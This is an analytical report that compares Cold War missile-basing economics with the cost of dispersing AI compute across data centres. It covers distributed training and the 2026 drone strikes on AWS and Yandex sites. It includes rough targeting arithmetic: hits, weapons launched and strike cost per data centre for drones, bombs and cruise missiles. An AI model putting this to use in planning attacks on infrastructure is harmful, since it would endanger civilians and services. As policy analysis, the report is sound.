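The MX figure is a marginal cost that excludes the missiles, which the government had already bought, so it understates the cost per warhead of a large-missile design. Adding $2 billion for the missiles raises the figure to about $23 million a warhead, still less than a third of Midgetman's.

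Much of the difference came from how much separate equipment the Air Force had to buy and operate. The MX force needed 25 trains, each carrying two missiles. Midgetman needed 500 hardened launchers that could leave the road, each pulled by a crewed tractor. GAO expected Midgetman to need many people to operate and maintain it, and running it would cost about $1 million a year per warhead, compared with $400,000 for the train-based MX.

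Midgetman launchers would also need about 10,000 square kilometres of government land in the south-west if they moved at random, and twice as much on alert. The Air Force could save money by parking them next to existing Minuteman silos in the northern states. The Soviet Union already had a single-warhead mobile missile, the SS-25, but it travelled on an unprotected truck. Hobson calculated that 500 SS-25s would need about 190,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Nebraska, to be as hard to attack as Midgetmen moving at random.

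The Pentagon could have cut the cost per warhead by putting two or three on each Midgetman, and officials raised the idea, but Congress insisted on one.

### Missiles that share a garrison

Hobson compared the ways of basing 500 warheads by their attack price. He assumed that the Soviets could not find individual missiles on the move, so they would have to cover the whole area where the missiles might be. His figures for the American options include these:

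| Basing | Warheads used per warhead destroyed |
|---|---|
| MX in silos | 0.2 |
| MX trains in garrison | 0.04 |
| MX trains, four hours after leaving | 2.9 |
| MX trains, a day after leaving | 40 |
| Midgetman in silos | 2.1 |
| Midgetman parked at Minuteman silos, less than two minutes after setting off | 0.6 |
| Midgetman parked at Minuteman silos, ten minutes after setting off | 4.8 |
| Midgetman moving at random, no warning | 2.6 |
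| Either missile hidden among 2,500 silos | 11 |

In a surprise attack, the trains would have been easier to destroy than the silos they were meant to replace. The 25 trains would have been parked at only seven bases, each with about 70 warheads, so an attacker would have had 86% fewer aim points than with 50 silos. One submarine could have attacked all seven bases with missiles that arrived within 15 minutes, and the trains would have needed about four hours to get far enough away. One submarine could also destroy a force of 500 SS-25s in their garrisons.

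Midgetman did better, but not as well as you would expect from 500 separate launchers. The launchers would be parked in pairs at 250 Minuteman silos, which the Soviets would probably attack anyway. For the first two minutes after the launchers set off, a warhead aimed at the silo would destroy them too, so they added no aim points and attacking them cost nothing extra. Hobson estimated that three submarines could cover the whole force, provided the Soviets developed submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy silos. Cutting both sides' arsenals would do little to protect either kind of garrison, because the attack needed so few warheads.

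When the missiles were hidden or widely scattered, the number of warheads on each hardly mattered. The attack price for the 2,500 silos is 11 for both the MX and Midgetman, because the attacker has to cover the same empty silos either way. The single warhead helps only if the concealment fails, when the attack price would drop to about 2 for single-warhead missiles and 0.2 for the MX. Small missiles would therefore keep some protection after being found, which the shelter plan did not offer.

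Hobson left money out of his comparison. Combining his survival rates with Welch's costs shows what Midgetman's extra cost would have bought. If the Soviets attacked without warning, about 4% of the warheads on the trains would survive, or 20 of the 500, at a cost of about $480 million each over twenty years. Dombey estimated that about 220 Midgetmen moving at random would survive a surprise attack in 1996 if the old treaty limits held, which works out at about $175 million each. After a day's warning, though, about 470 warheads on trains would survive even a barrage of 1,500, for only $20 million each. (The estimates assume different attacks, so these figures are rough.)

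So the choice between the missiles depended largely on how much warning a president would get and whether he would act on it. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *MX and Midgetman* (1989) said the trains alone would be enough if a surprise attack were impossible and the country were sure to scramble them in time, and that Midgetman might be enough if cost didn't matter.

### Three ways to answer more Soviet warheads

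Dombey also calculated what it would take to keep the small missiles safe if the Soviets expanded their arsenal. Without treaty limits, the Soviets might have about 21,100 warheads in 1996, about 5,800 more than with limits, and fewer than 65 of the 500 Midgetmen would survive. She priced three ways to ensure that at least 250 survived. The last column is calculated from Soviet costs of $6 million to $8 million a warhead, based on the estimates in the shelter debate.

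| American response | Added life-cycle cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,436 more single-warhead missiles | $73 billion | 0.5–0.6 |
| Put two warheads on half the original missiles and buy 593 more two-warhead missiles | $30 billion | 1.2–1.5 |
| Base half the missiles at Minuteman fields in the north | $2 billion | 17–23 |

The ratios are rough. The Soviet prices are in older dollars, so adjusting for inflation would raise the ratios, while putting several warheads on each missile would lower them. The order of the three options is unlikely to change, because the gap between $2 billion and $73 billion is so large.

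Buying more single-warhead missiles was the worst response, even though it best fitted the principle of making each target less valuable. Each missile cost about $51 million to buy and operate but did not enlarge the area the Soviets had to attack, so the same barrage could still destroy the same share of the force. Adding land worked much like adding empty shelters, because it forced the Soviets to cover more ground without the United States buying another missile.

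### Why the United States cancelled Midgetman

By 1989 the two missiles were competing for the same shrinking budget. Brent Collins, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, concluded in a study of the small missile that the trains could fill most of its intended roles at significantly less cost. President George H. W. Bush proposed building both, because neither had enough support in Congress to survive alone. He delayed Midgetman's first deployment by four years, to 1997, because the Pentagon could not afford to deploy both at once. He was vague about the number of Midgetmen, but Dudney reported that 300 was likely. The Senate accepted the plan, but the House reduced funding for the trains and eliminated it for Midgetman.

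Then the threat that justified the cost receded. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (1991) found that the Pentagon was reconsidering the 1997 deployment date because the international situation had changed, a new treaty would reduce the Soviet threat, and mobile missiles were expensive to buy and operate. The Pentagon's budget for 1992 to 1997 was too small to deploy the missile on time anyway. Bush cancelled it in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved.

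Lowering the value of each target, whether a missile or a data centre, helps only if an attacker has to hit the targets separately and the owner can afford the extra cost per unit. The trains did not meet the first condition when they were in garrison. Midgetman met it if the launchers moved at random, but Congress would not keep paying several times as much per warhead once the danger seemed smaller.

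Hobson thought that leaving the missiles in their existing silos and removing warheads could pass both tests more cheaply, at least for a while. The silos were already paid for and miles apart. In his example, the United States would retire the silo-based MX, keep 350 three-warhead Minutemen, and fill another 450 silos with single-warhead missiles. The price of attacking the American silos would rise from 0.6 to 1.1. The country would have 500 fewer warheads in silos but could put 500 more on submarines, keeping its total at 4,900. Hobson recommended this only as an interim measure, because an attacker with more reliable weapons could send a single warhead at each silo and still destroy about 90% of the missiles.

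## What does it cost to spread AI compute over more sites?

AI companies are putting more compute at each site, whereas the Scowcroft Commission wanted the United States to keep less at each target. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site on its latest list is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts, enough to power a city like San Diego.

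### Where the compute is now

In September 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites, which it estimated held about 44% of the world's AI compute. Its later list has 99 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives their share as 46% in early December, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The estimate also depends on how many sites Epoch AI has found. It was 27% in July, when the list had just over 60 sites, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

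The five largest sites together have 4,419 megawatts for computing hardware, 28% of the total for all 99. If compute is roughly proportional to power, about an eighth of the world's AI compute is in five places. The other 94 sites average 120 megawatts. Data centres in general are smaller still. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, reported 23 gigawatts under construction at 831 sites in September 2025, an average of 28 megawatts each. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.)

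Most of the large AI sites are in the United States, and 37 of the 99 are in five states: Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records and production data indicate that about 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

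Much less is known about how China spreads its share. Only three of the 86 sites on the September list were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. One of the best documented is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it had 42 megawatts in June 2025 and 170 by August 2026, as Huawei finished one building after another. Even so, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's.

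China has plenty of other data centres. *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, cites estimates of 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has 89 data centres running or planned. China is short of advanced chips, so it could add sites more easily by splitting up the chips it has than by buying more.

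Neither country can hide a large site the way the Air Force hoped to hide its missiles. Epoch AI finds large sites on commercial satellite images, though it is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. An owner who splits its compute among large sites therefore adds aim points, but an attacker can find each site and each one holds chips, so none would waste warheads the way the empty shelters would.

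One entry in Epoch AI's list can also contain several aim points. The list usually counts buildings less than about ten kilometres apart as one data centre, and one conventional warhead can destroy only a much smaller area.

### A training run over 23 sites

Splitting a company's compute across sites is hardest when all of it is training one model. For each batch of data, every group of chips calculates how the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change. The groups then combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. If the groups are in different states, they must send these results to each other after every batch.

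Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how to spread 10 gigawatts of data centres (including cooling and other overheads) over 23 sites. Together they would have about six times the hardware power of Colossus 2. The purpose was to get enough electricity, not to protect against attack. No single place in the United States had that much power to spare, so each data centre would be built beside a gas power plant in the eastern half of the country with 307 to 779 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable would connect the sites.

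The researchers chose the plants for their power, so some are close together. In two pairs, the plants are within about a kilometre of each other, so the 23 sites count as 21 under Epoch AI's own ten-kilometre rule.

The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days. The researchers estimated that the run would need about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. They wanted the exchange between sites to take no more than 5% of that, or about a quarter of a second. The time has two parts:

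exchange time = (length of ring × 5 microseconds per kilometre) + (size of update ÷ capacity of link)

The ring is 4,800 kilometres long, so light takes 24 milliseconds to go round it. The update is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits). A link that carries 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, would send it in about 190 milliseconds. Together these take a little over 210 milliseconds, which is within the limit. In the worst case, the chips sit idle while they wait and the 100-day run takes up to five days longer.

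The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million would go to buying and burying the fibre and $120 million to switches at the 23 sites. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips about $150 billion, so the network would be less than 0.2% of the total.

Adding capacity to the cables between sites is cheap once the trench exists, because the trench is most of a cable's cost. Burying fibre costs about $53,000 a kilometre, while the fibre needed to carry 6 petabits a second costs about $6,700 a kilometre. At Epoch AI's prices, doubling the capacity of every link would cost about $150 million and save up to 2% of the training time, which is worth about $3 billion of chip racks.

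Nobody has built anything like this ring, so the evidence comes from much smaller tests. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Virginia. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site. This is a vendor's own result, and Epoch AI's cluster would have about 1,200 times as many chips.

The $410 million may also be too low. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Those contracts may cover much more than training, but even $10 billion spread over 23 sites would come to about $435 million per site, or 3% to 4% of the cost of a site and its chips.

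### Costs that the network price leaves out

A company's largest loss from splitting a training run is chip time. A run that takes 4% longer is roughly like owning 4% fewer chips, which on $150 billion of chips is a loss of $6 billion, about fifteen times the price of the network. Almost all of that loss comes with the first split. Each link carries the whole update however many sites are in the ring, so sending it takes 190 milliseconds with two sites or with 23.

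After that, each added site lengthens the ring. The average gap between Epoch AI's sites is about 209 kilometres, which adds one millisecond to each exchange and 0.02% to the training time, equivalent to about $33 million in chips. So a company that trains everything in one place faces a threshold cost of up to $6 billion, or less if it buys faster links, while a company that already trains across two sites can add a third for much less. The shelters also had a threshold, but it depended on how many warheads the Soviets had, whereas this one depends only on the company's own engineering.

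Every site also needs its own grid connection, backup power, maintenance crew and guards. Epoch AI applied an average construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt of computing hardware to sites of all sizes, without estimating the cost of this duplication. Its later cost estimates for real data centres do the same, so they cannot show whether a small site costs more per megawatt than a large one.

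Cost also depends on location. The $11.7 million is an average over 19 American markets, which ranged from $9.3 million in San Antonio to $15 million in Reno. A company building one site can choose a cheap market, but a company building 23 sites far apart will have to accept some expensive ones.

Epoch AI also named permits as a cost but did not estimate it. Each state has its own rules, and a cable that crosses several states needs permission in all of them. American requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. All 23 sites are above that size, so splitting compute into sites this large would not by itself avoid the wait, although some companies have avoided it temporarily by generating their own power.

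Hardware can also sit idle. In the 23-site run, every site has to wait for the slowest one after every batch, and more sites and longer cables create more chances for failure. Some idleness is necessary to get power at all. One study cited by Epoch AI found that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if they cut their use at peak demand for 22 hours a year, a quarter of 1% of the time. For comparison, the sites on Epoch AI's list typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

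Epoch AI concluded that companies would rather build one large campus if they could get the power. Consistent with this, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists five sites whose owners plan to expand them to between 1,500 and 2,300 megawatts by 2028. Transformer sees the push for giant sites, even though power for them is hard to find, as a sign that companies think splitting compute across sites costs them a good deal.

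Companies also have reasons to split their compute that have nothing to do with attack. Utilities are reluctant to build power lines for a single multi-gigawatt customer that might go bankrupt, and prefer several smaller ones. Epoch AI expects companies that want more than 10 gigawatts for one cluster to spread it over sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. If a company would have split its compute anyway to get enough power, the protection against strikes costs it nothing extra.

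### Training with fewer exchanges

A company that cannot lay its own fibre can have its sites exchange results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for many batches, and then the sites combine their changes. In the original experiments, sites could train on as many as 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, so the links carried about 500 times less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews this research.

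Later versions cut the traffic in other ways. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in pieces while training continues and rounds each number to 4 bits instead of 32. Rounding loses information, so programmers often store the error and add it to the next exchange.

The price is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and combining them wastes some of the work. The waste grows with the number of sites. In published experiments, going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the chips, so a company would need 1.5 times the compute to get the same model. If every eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the compute needed is:

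compute needed, relative to one cluster = N^0.195

Here N is the number of sites. The formula gives these figures:

| Sites | Compute needed, relative to one cluster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 (measured) |
| 23 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 6 |

Epoch AI made the same extrapolation to 10,000 sites and called it naive. There is little evidence beyond eight sites, and better methods could lower all of these numbers.

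The table shows why large companies prefer fibre. With DiLoCo, a company that spread $150 billion of chips over 23 sites would need about $126 billion more in chips to train the same model in the same time. Epoch AI's fibre ring would cost it $410 million and lengthen training by at most 5%. Low-communication training is mainly useful to groups that have to rely on links they don't own.

The published runs of this kind are small. Epoch AI found that the largest used about 1,000 times less compute than the biggest models of 2025. In one of these runs, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers spread over the internet. The computers worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results, so they trained about 84% of the time. The finished model scored about as well as another developer's model trained with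 a similar amount of compute, which suggests the loss of quality was modest, though this is a single comparison.

Simulations suggest a larger cost penalty for bigger models. Rahman (2026) estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much over ordinary internet links as in one cluster. The estimate appears in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

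Decoupled DiLoCo (2026), the newest member of the family, is asynchronous, so the sites do not all have to stop and exchange results at the same moment. Rahman describes it as able to tolerate partial hardware failures and different types of chip in one run. For a company worried about attack, the tolerance of failures could matter more than the reduction in traffic. In a run where every site waits for all the others, losing one site would halt the other 22 until engineers reorganised the work, and splitting the compute would do little good. An asynchronous run could carry on with the remaining sites.

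Bandwidth also limits how small the sites can be. In Epoch AI's ring, the racks at each site must feed two links of 6 petabits a second each. A rack can send 28.8 terabits a second (a terabit is a thousandth of a petabit), so a site needs at least 417 racks, or about 82 megawatts. Separate devices that combine the results could halve this minimum, and a smaller model would lower it further because its updates would be smaller. Epoch AI saw little reason to go beyond 1,000 sites, since very small data centres have few advantages except perhaps being easier to conceal.

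### Work that splits more easily

Both the ring and DiLoCo deal with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge amount of data. Epoch AI chose pretraining as a worst case and expected a real 10-gigawatt cluster to spend much of its time on other work.

Much of that work would be reinforcement learning. The chips run the model on many problems, a program scores the answers, and the chips adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers takes more chip time than adjusting the model, and a group of chips can do it without communicating with other groups. The group's copy of the model can be out of date, often by two to five updates, so new answers and new updates can travel at the same time.

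Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model in this way with more than 800 sets of computers. Training used four times as much compute to produce answers as to update the model. The researcher Ege Erdil told the publication Transformer that reinforcement learning was less well understood than pretraining, so these early results may not hold for the largest models.

Inference, or running a finished model for its users, is even easier to divide among sites. Each site can answer its own users' requests without communicating with the others. Research experiments are also easy to divide, because many are small enough to run at one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes an estimate that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

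A company could therefore spread a large share of its chips over many sites with almost no loss of speed and keep pretraining at its few largest sites. Those sites would still be valuable targets, though. If a quarter of the company's compute is used for pretraining and stays in one place, spreading the rest protects only the other three-quarters.

### The cost of one more site

The table uses Epoch AI's figures to estimate what a company that already trains across several sites would pay to add one, either by splitting its existing compute or by buying new chips. It covers a 435-megawatt site, the average in the 23-site design, and a 100-megawatt site. Power figures include cooling and other overheads. The new-site prices come from Epoch AI's newer cost model, at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, with a little over two-thirds going to servers and the network inside the site.

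| | 435-megawatt site | 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre and switches | $18 million | $18 million |
| Slower training (worst case) | $33 million | $33 million |
| Duplicated equipment, staff and permits (assumed) | $206 million | $47 million |
| **Cost of adding a site by splitting** | **about $260 million** | **about $100 million** |
| Construction, land and utility works | $4.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
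| Servers and internal network | $8.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| **Cost of adding a site with new chips** | **about $13 billion** | **about $3 billion** |

Duplication makes up most of the cost of splitting the larger site, and the figure used for it, 5% of the site's construction cost, is an assumption. If duplication added only 1%, splitting would cost about $90 million for the larger site and $60 million for the smaller. If the company had to build in a place as expensive as Reno instead of an average one, construction would cost 28% more, and splitting would cost about $1.4 billion for the larger site and $360 million for the smaller. The fibre and the slower training matter less, although a company that paid for links on the scale of Microsoft's contracts would spend several hundred million dollars more per site. If the sites were used for reinforcement learning and inference, the cost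 of slower training would be close to zero.

The figures also leave out the cost of the first split, which could be billions of dollars in lost chip time for a company with all its training in one place. Most large developers have probably paid some of this already. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model across several nearby buildings, and Microsoft has said it wants to train across regions.

Buying new chips costs 30 to 50 times as much as splitting compute over more sites, but for an American company that is expanding anyway, the relevant cost is still that of splitting.

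In China, the splitting cost is more realistic for a different reason: chips are what its companies find hardest to buy. Building may also be cheaper there. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction around Ulanqab costs about 20% less than in China's larger cities, according to Világgazdaság. A new data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build in China and 18 to 24 in the United States, so an owner in either country who waited for a crisis before spreading its chips would probably be too late.

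## What does it cost to strike one more site?

A company that already trains its models at several sites would pay roughly $100 million to move some of its chips to an extra 100-megawatt site, or $260 million for a 435-megawatt one. The cost-exchange ratio compares that cost with the strike cost per site. The strike cost is the full price of the weapons and delivery needed to disable one site with a stated level of confidence, including the attacker's losses on the way.

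The attacker's costs were easier to estimate in the shelter debate, because one working nuclear warhead would almost always destroy one shelter. A conventional weapon may wreck part of a building and leave the rest of the campus running, so an attacker may need many hits per site. The attacker also has to launch spares, because some weapons fail and air defences stop others.

### The parts of the price

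The strike cost per site has a simple form:

strike cost per site = weapons launched × (price of one weapon + cost of delivering it)

The number launched depends on how many hits the site requires and what share of the weapons arrive and work:

weapons launched, on average = hits needed ÷ share that arrive and work

Suppose a site requires ten hits and 80% of the attacker's missiles arrive and work. An attacker would need 12.5 missiles on average to get ten hits, but launching 12 would produce them only 56% of the time. Launching 15 raises the chance to 94%. At $2 million each, 15 missiles cost $30 million, not counting delivery. All the estimates below include enough weapons for at least a 90% chance of getting the required hits.

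In this arithmetic, each missile succeeds or fails independently. If a defence or a navigation fault stops many at once, the attacker needs more spare missiles or a second strike.

The number of hits needed is the least certain input. News accounts of the 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Russia name the sites but not the number of drones sent to each. They suggest that a few hits can be enough. In Bahrain, a drone that came down near an Amazon building knocked out part of the company's cloud service. A drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage, according to the Associated Press report *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026). But when Ukrainian drones hit a data centre belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company, Yandex said that only part of it had stopped working.

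For a campus with several buildings, the estimates here assume ten hits in the low case and fifty in the high case. These numbers are probably too low for drones, which carry much less explosive than missiles and so would have to hit more often.

### Three kinds of weapon

The prices in this part are rounded working figures, in line with those widely reported up to 2025. They do not come from a current budget, and the wars of 2026 may have raised them. The shares of weapons that reach their targets are also assumptions.

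A long-range cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies into its target. Ships and aircraft can launch the American Tomahawk and similar missiles from many hundreds of kilometres away, and each costs about $2 million. A guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with a steering kit. It costs about $40,000, but an aircraft has to carry it close to the target. A one-way attack drone is a slow aircraft that crashes into its target and explodes. Cost estimates for Iran's Shahed and similar drones mostly fall between $20,000 and $55,000, and the calculations here use $50,000.

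Governments often publish more than one price for the same weapon. The lowest covers only the cost of making one more. Others add spare parts and test equipment, or a share of the development cost. A cost-exchange ratio should use the lowest price plus the cost of maintaining the weapon until someone uses it, unless the attacker has to design a new weapon or build a new factory to keep up with the defender's sites.

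Delivery can cost much more than the weapon, and guided bombs show this best. Assume that 90% of them work, so that 13 bombs are enough for ten hits, and that a fighter aircraft costing $80 million carries four on each flight. The 13 bombs cost about $500,000 and take four flights. If each flight costs $200,000 to operate and has a 1% chance of losing the aircraft, the expected cost is $1 million a flight, and the strike costs about $4.5 million. If the chance of a loss is 10%, the strike costs $33 million. The bombs are cheaper than the cruise missiles until the attacker loses an aircraft on about one flight in eleven. (This leaves out the crews, the refuelling aircraft and the escorts, which would bring the break-even point down.)

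The table gives the strike cost per site for each kind of attacker, assuming that 80% of the missiles, 90% of the bombs and 20% of the drones arrive and work.

| Attacker and weapon | Ten hits | Fifty hits |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, one-way drones | $3.5 million | $15 million |
| Neighbour, guided bombs, 1% of flights lost | $4.5 million | $17 million |
| Neighbour, guided bombs, 10% of flights lost | $33 million | $125 million |
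| Distant, cruise missiles from ships it already owns | $30 million | $136 million |
| Distant, cruise missiles from ships it must buy for the purpose | $420 million | $1.9 billion |

The last row assumes a destroyer that costs $2.5 billion, has 96 launch tubes and fires each one once. That adds about $26 million to the cost of each missile. This is an extreme case, because a navy uses its ships for many purposes and can reload them. If the destroyer fired ten full loads over its life, ten hits would cost about $70 million.

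An attacker that already has enough ships can leave their price out of the cost of striking one more site until the defender adds so many sites that the attacker needs more ships.

### An attacker next door and one an ocean away

The difference between the first row and the fourth is mostly distance. Iran lies just across the Gulf from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, so its cheap drones can reach data centres there. Ukrainian drones have reached sites deep inside Russia, including one in St Petersburg. No drone in this price range can cross the Pacific, so China and the United States would have to move launchers much closer before using such drones against each other's territory.

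In a June 2026 analysis for the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, who study conflict at the US Naval War College, write that the United States and China will have most of their data centres on their own soil, which they think gives some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. They worry more about concentration. Companies have announced campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 in Montana, and if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen such places, planners will have to consider sabotage and cyberattacks as well as missiles.

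The strike-cost formula leaves out sabotage and cyberattacks, either of which could be cheaper than a missile. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have mapped these alternatives in a model of national AI power, described in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The model is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate what they would cost.

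Some of an owner's sites can also be closer to an attacker than others. Vogt and Kollars point to new clusters of data centres in southern Taiwan and in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, where American companies have invested heavily. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, and think it more likely to put pressure on the government. In southern Taiwan, however, an invading army might want to seize the data centres intact. On the figures above, moving a site from within drone range to the interior of a large country could multiply an attacker's costs by about nine, not counting any ships it has to buy.

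### Why stocks can run out before money does

The calculation so far assumes that an attacker can buy as many weapons as it can afford, which is doubtful for cruise missiles. Covering all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would take about 1,500 missiles ($3 billion) at ten hits per site, or about 6,700 ($13.5 billion) at fifty. These are modest sums for a large military, but getting that many missiles would be harder. American stocks of long-range cruise missiles are usually estimated in the thousands, and factories have added hundreds a year. At 500 a year, it would take three years to make 1,500 missiles and more than thirteen to make 6,700.

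The race therefore depends partly on how fast each side can build. In the 18 months that the quickest American data centres take to build, a factory making 500 missiles a year would produce 750, enough to strike 50 more sites at ten hits each but only 11 at fifty. If the owners added sites faster than that, the attacker would fall behind until it built more factories, however much money it had.

As with Soviet warheads in the shelter debate, the real cost of using a scarce missile is the value of the best other target it could have hit, such as an airfield or a ship, which may be far more than $2 million. Missile stocks can shrink quickly. ABC News reports that the American war with Iran drained stocks of Patriot interceptors, the American missiles that Ukraine uses to shoot down ballistic missiles, and that Russia took advantage of the shortage to step up its attacks on Ukraine.

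Stocks are much less of a limit for drones. If 20% get through, covering the 99 sites would take about 6,800 drones at ten hits each. Russia has launched thousands of long-range drones in a single month. A neighbour with similar industry could cover a growing list of sites from current production, though its drones would still have to get past any air defences.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

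The best-documented strikes on commercial data centres took place in March 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran responded with drones and missiles against Gulf states that host American bases. The places hit included data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company.

On Sunday 1 March AWS reported that "objects" had struck one of its UAE data centres, causing sparks and a fire. It first blamed drones on the afternoon of 2 March, Pacific time, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE directly, and another had come down close to one in Bahrain. AWS described structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Help Net Security attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a drone that defenders had shot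 down. If so, intercepting the drone did not prevent damage to the site.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres placed far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. At first, two of the three UAE zones and one Bahrain zone stopped working, The Stack reported. In April, an attack disrupted a second Bahrain zone and took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). By September, AWS listed all three UAE zones as affected. Separating the zones protected customers against accidents, but two UAE zones failed within a day or so because the attacker could choose to hit both.

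Estimates of the repair time kept growing. In the first days, AWS said that recovery would be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Its status page later indicated that recovery would take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and gave no date for their return. It promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027. In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*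 (2026).

Customers recovered much faster than the buildings. AWS said that most had been able to restart in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). This was possible because AWS had room for them in data centres elsewhere.

Little is public about how much the damage cost. The AWS updates that these outlets quote don't give a figure. News Quantified, a weak source, relays a Forbes report that AWS gave affected customers about $150 million in credits, and that insurance did not cover the damage because policies usually exclude war. The credits are lost income, not repair costs, but they give a rough floor for the damage. The same amount would have paid for 3,000 drones at $50,000 each. Unless Iran used at least that many on the three sites, the damage ratio was above 1 even before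 counting the buildings and servers.

Amazon's loss was small. The credits came to about a third of 1% of its cloud revenue for the second quarter of 2026, which was $42.2 billion. The Gulf states may have more to lose. Construction on AI projects worth more than $100 billion has mostly continued, though insurance costs have risen sharply. The UAE is considering breaking up a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus into a network of data centres across the country, EnterpriseAM reports, citing Reuters. This would add aim points, but on the assumptions in the table, striking each one would cost Iran only about $3.5 million to $15 million more in drones, because all would still be within easy reach.

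### Five data centres in eleven days

Between 8 and 18 October 2026, after Russia had hit several Ukrainian data centres, Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres, a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and another serving the social network VKontakte. The Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point said its FP-1 drones had hit the Yandex site in the Kaluga region and completely disabled several modules there, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026).

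Yandex had five or six data centres, depending on the report. ABC News reported that it had practised for the loss of one, but it lost the use of all or part of three within four days. After the second strike, an analyst at the investment company T-Investments warned that Yandex could shift work to its remaining sites only if the attacks stopped. Spreading its work across sites had protected Yandex against losing one of them, but its spare capacity was sized for accidents. To keep working through an attack, a company needs enough spare capacity to cover all the sites an attacker can disable before the company repairs them.

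Russia's size did not protect the company either. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Russia had a big country to cover and not enough air defence to do it. Distance therefore protects a defender less than it appears to on a map, at least when the attacker is on the same continent.

Yandex got its services back much sooner than AWS did. It opened a replacement cloud zone in 13 days and restored its main services by the end of October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). By 10 November it had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84% was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)).

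Replacing the equipment takes longer. An industry source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Most of the experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years. One of them, the activist Mikhail Klimarev, said the strikes had put Russia far behind in the AI race.

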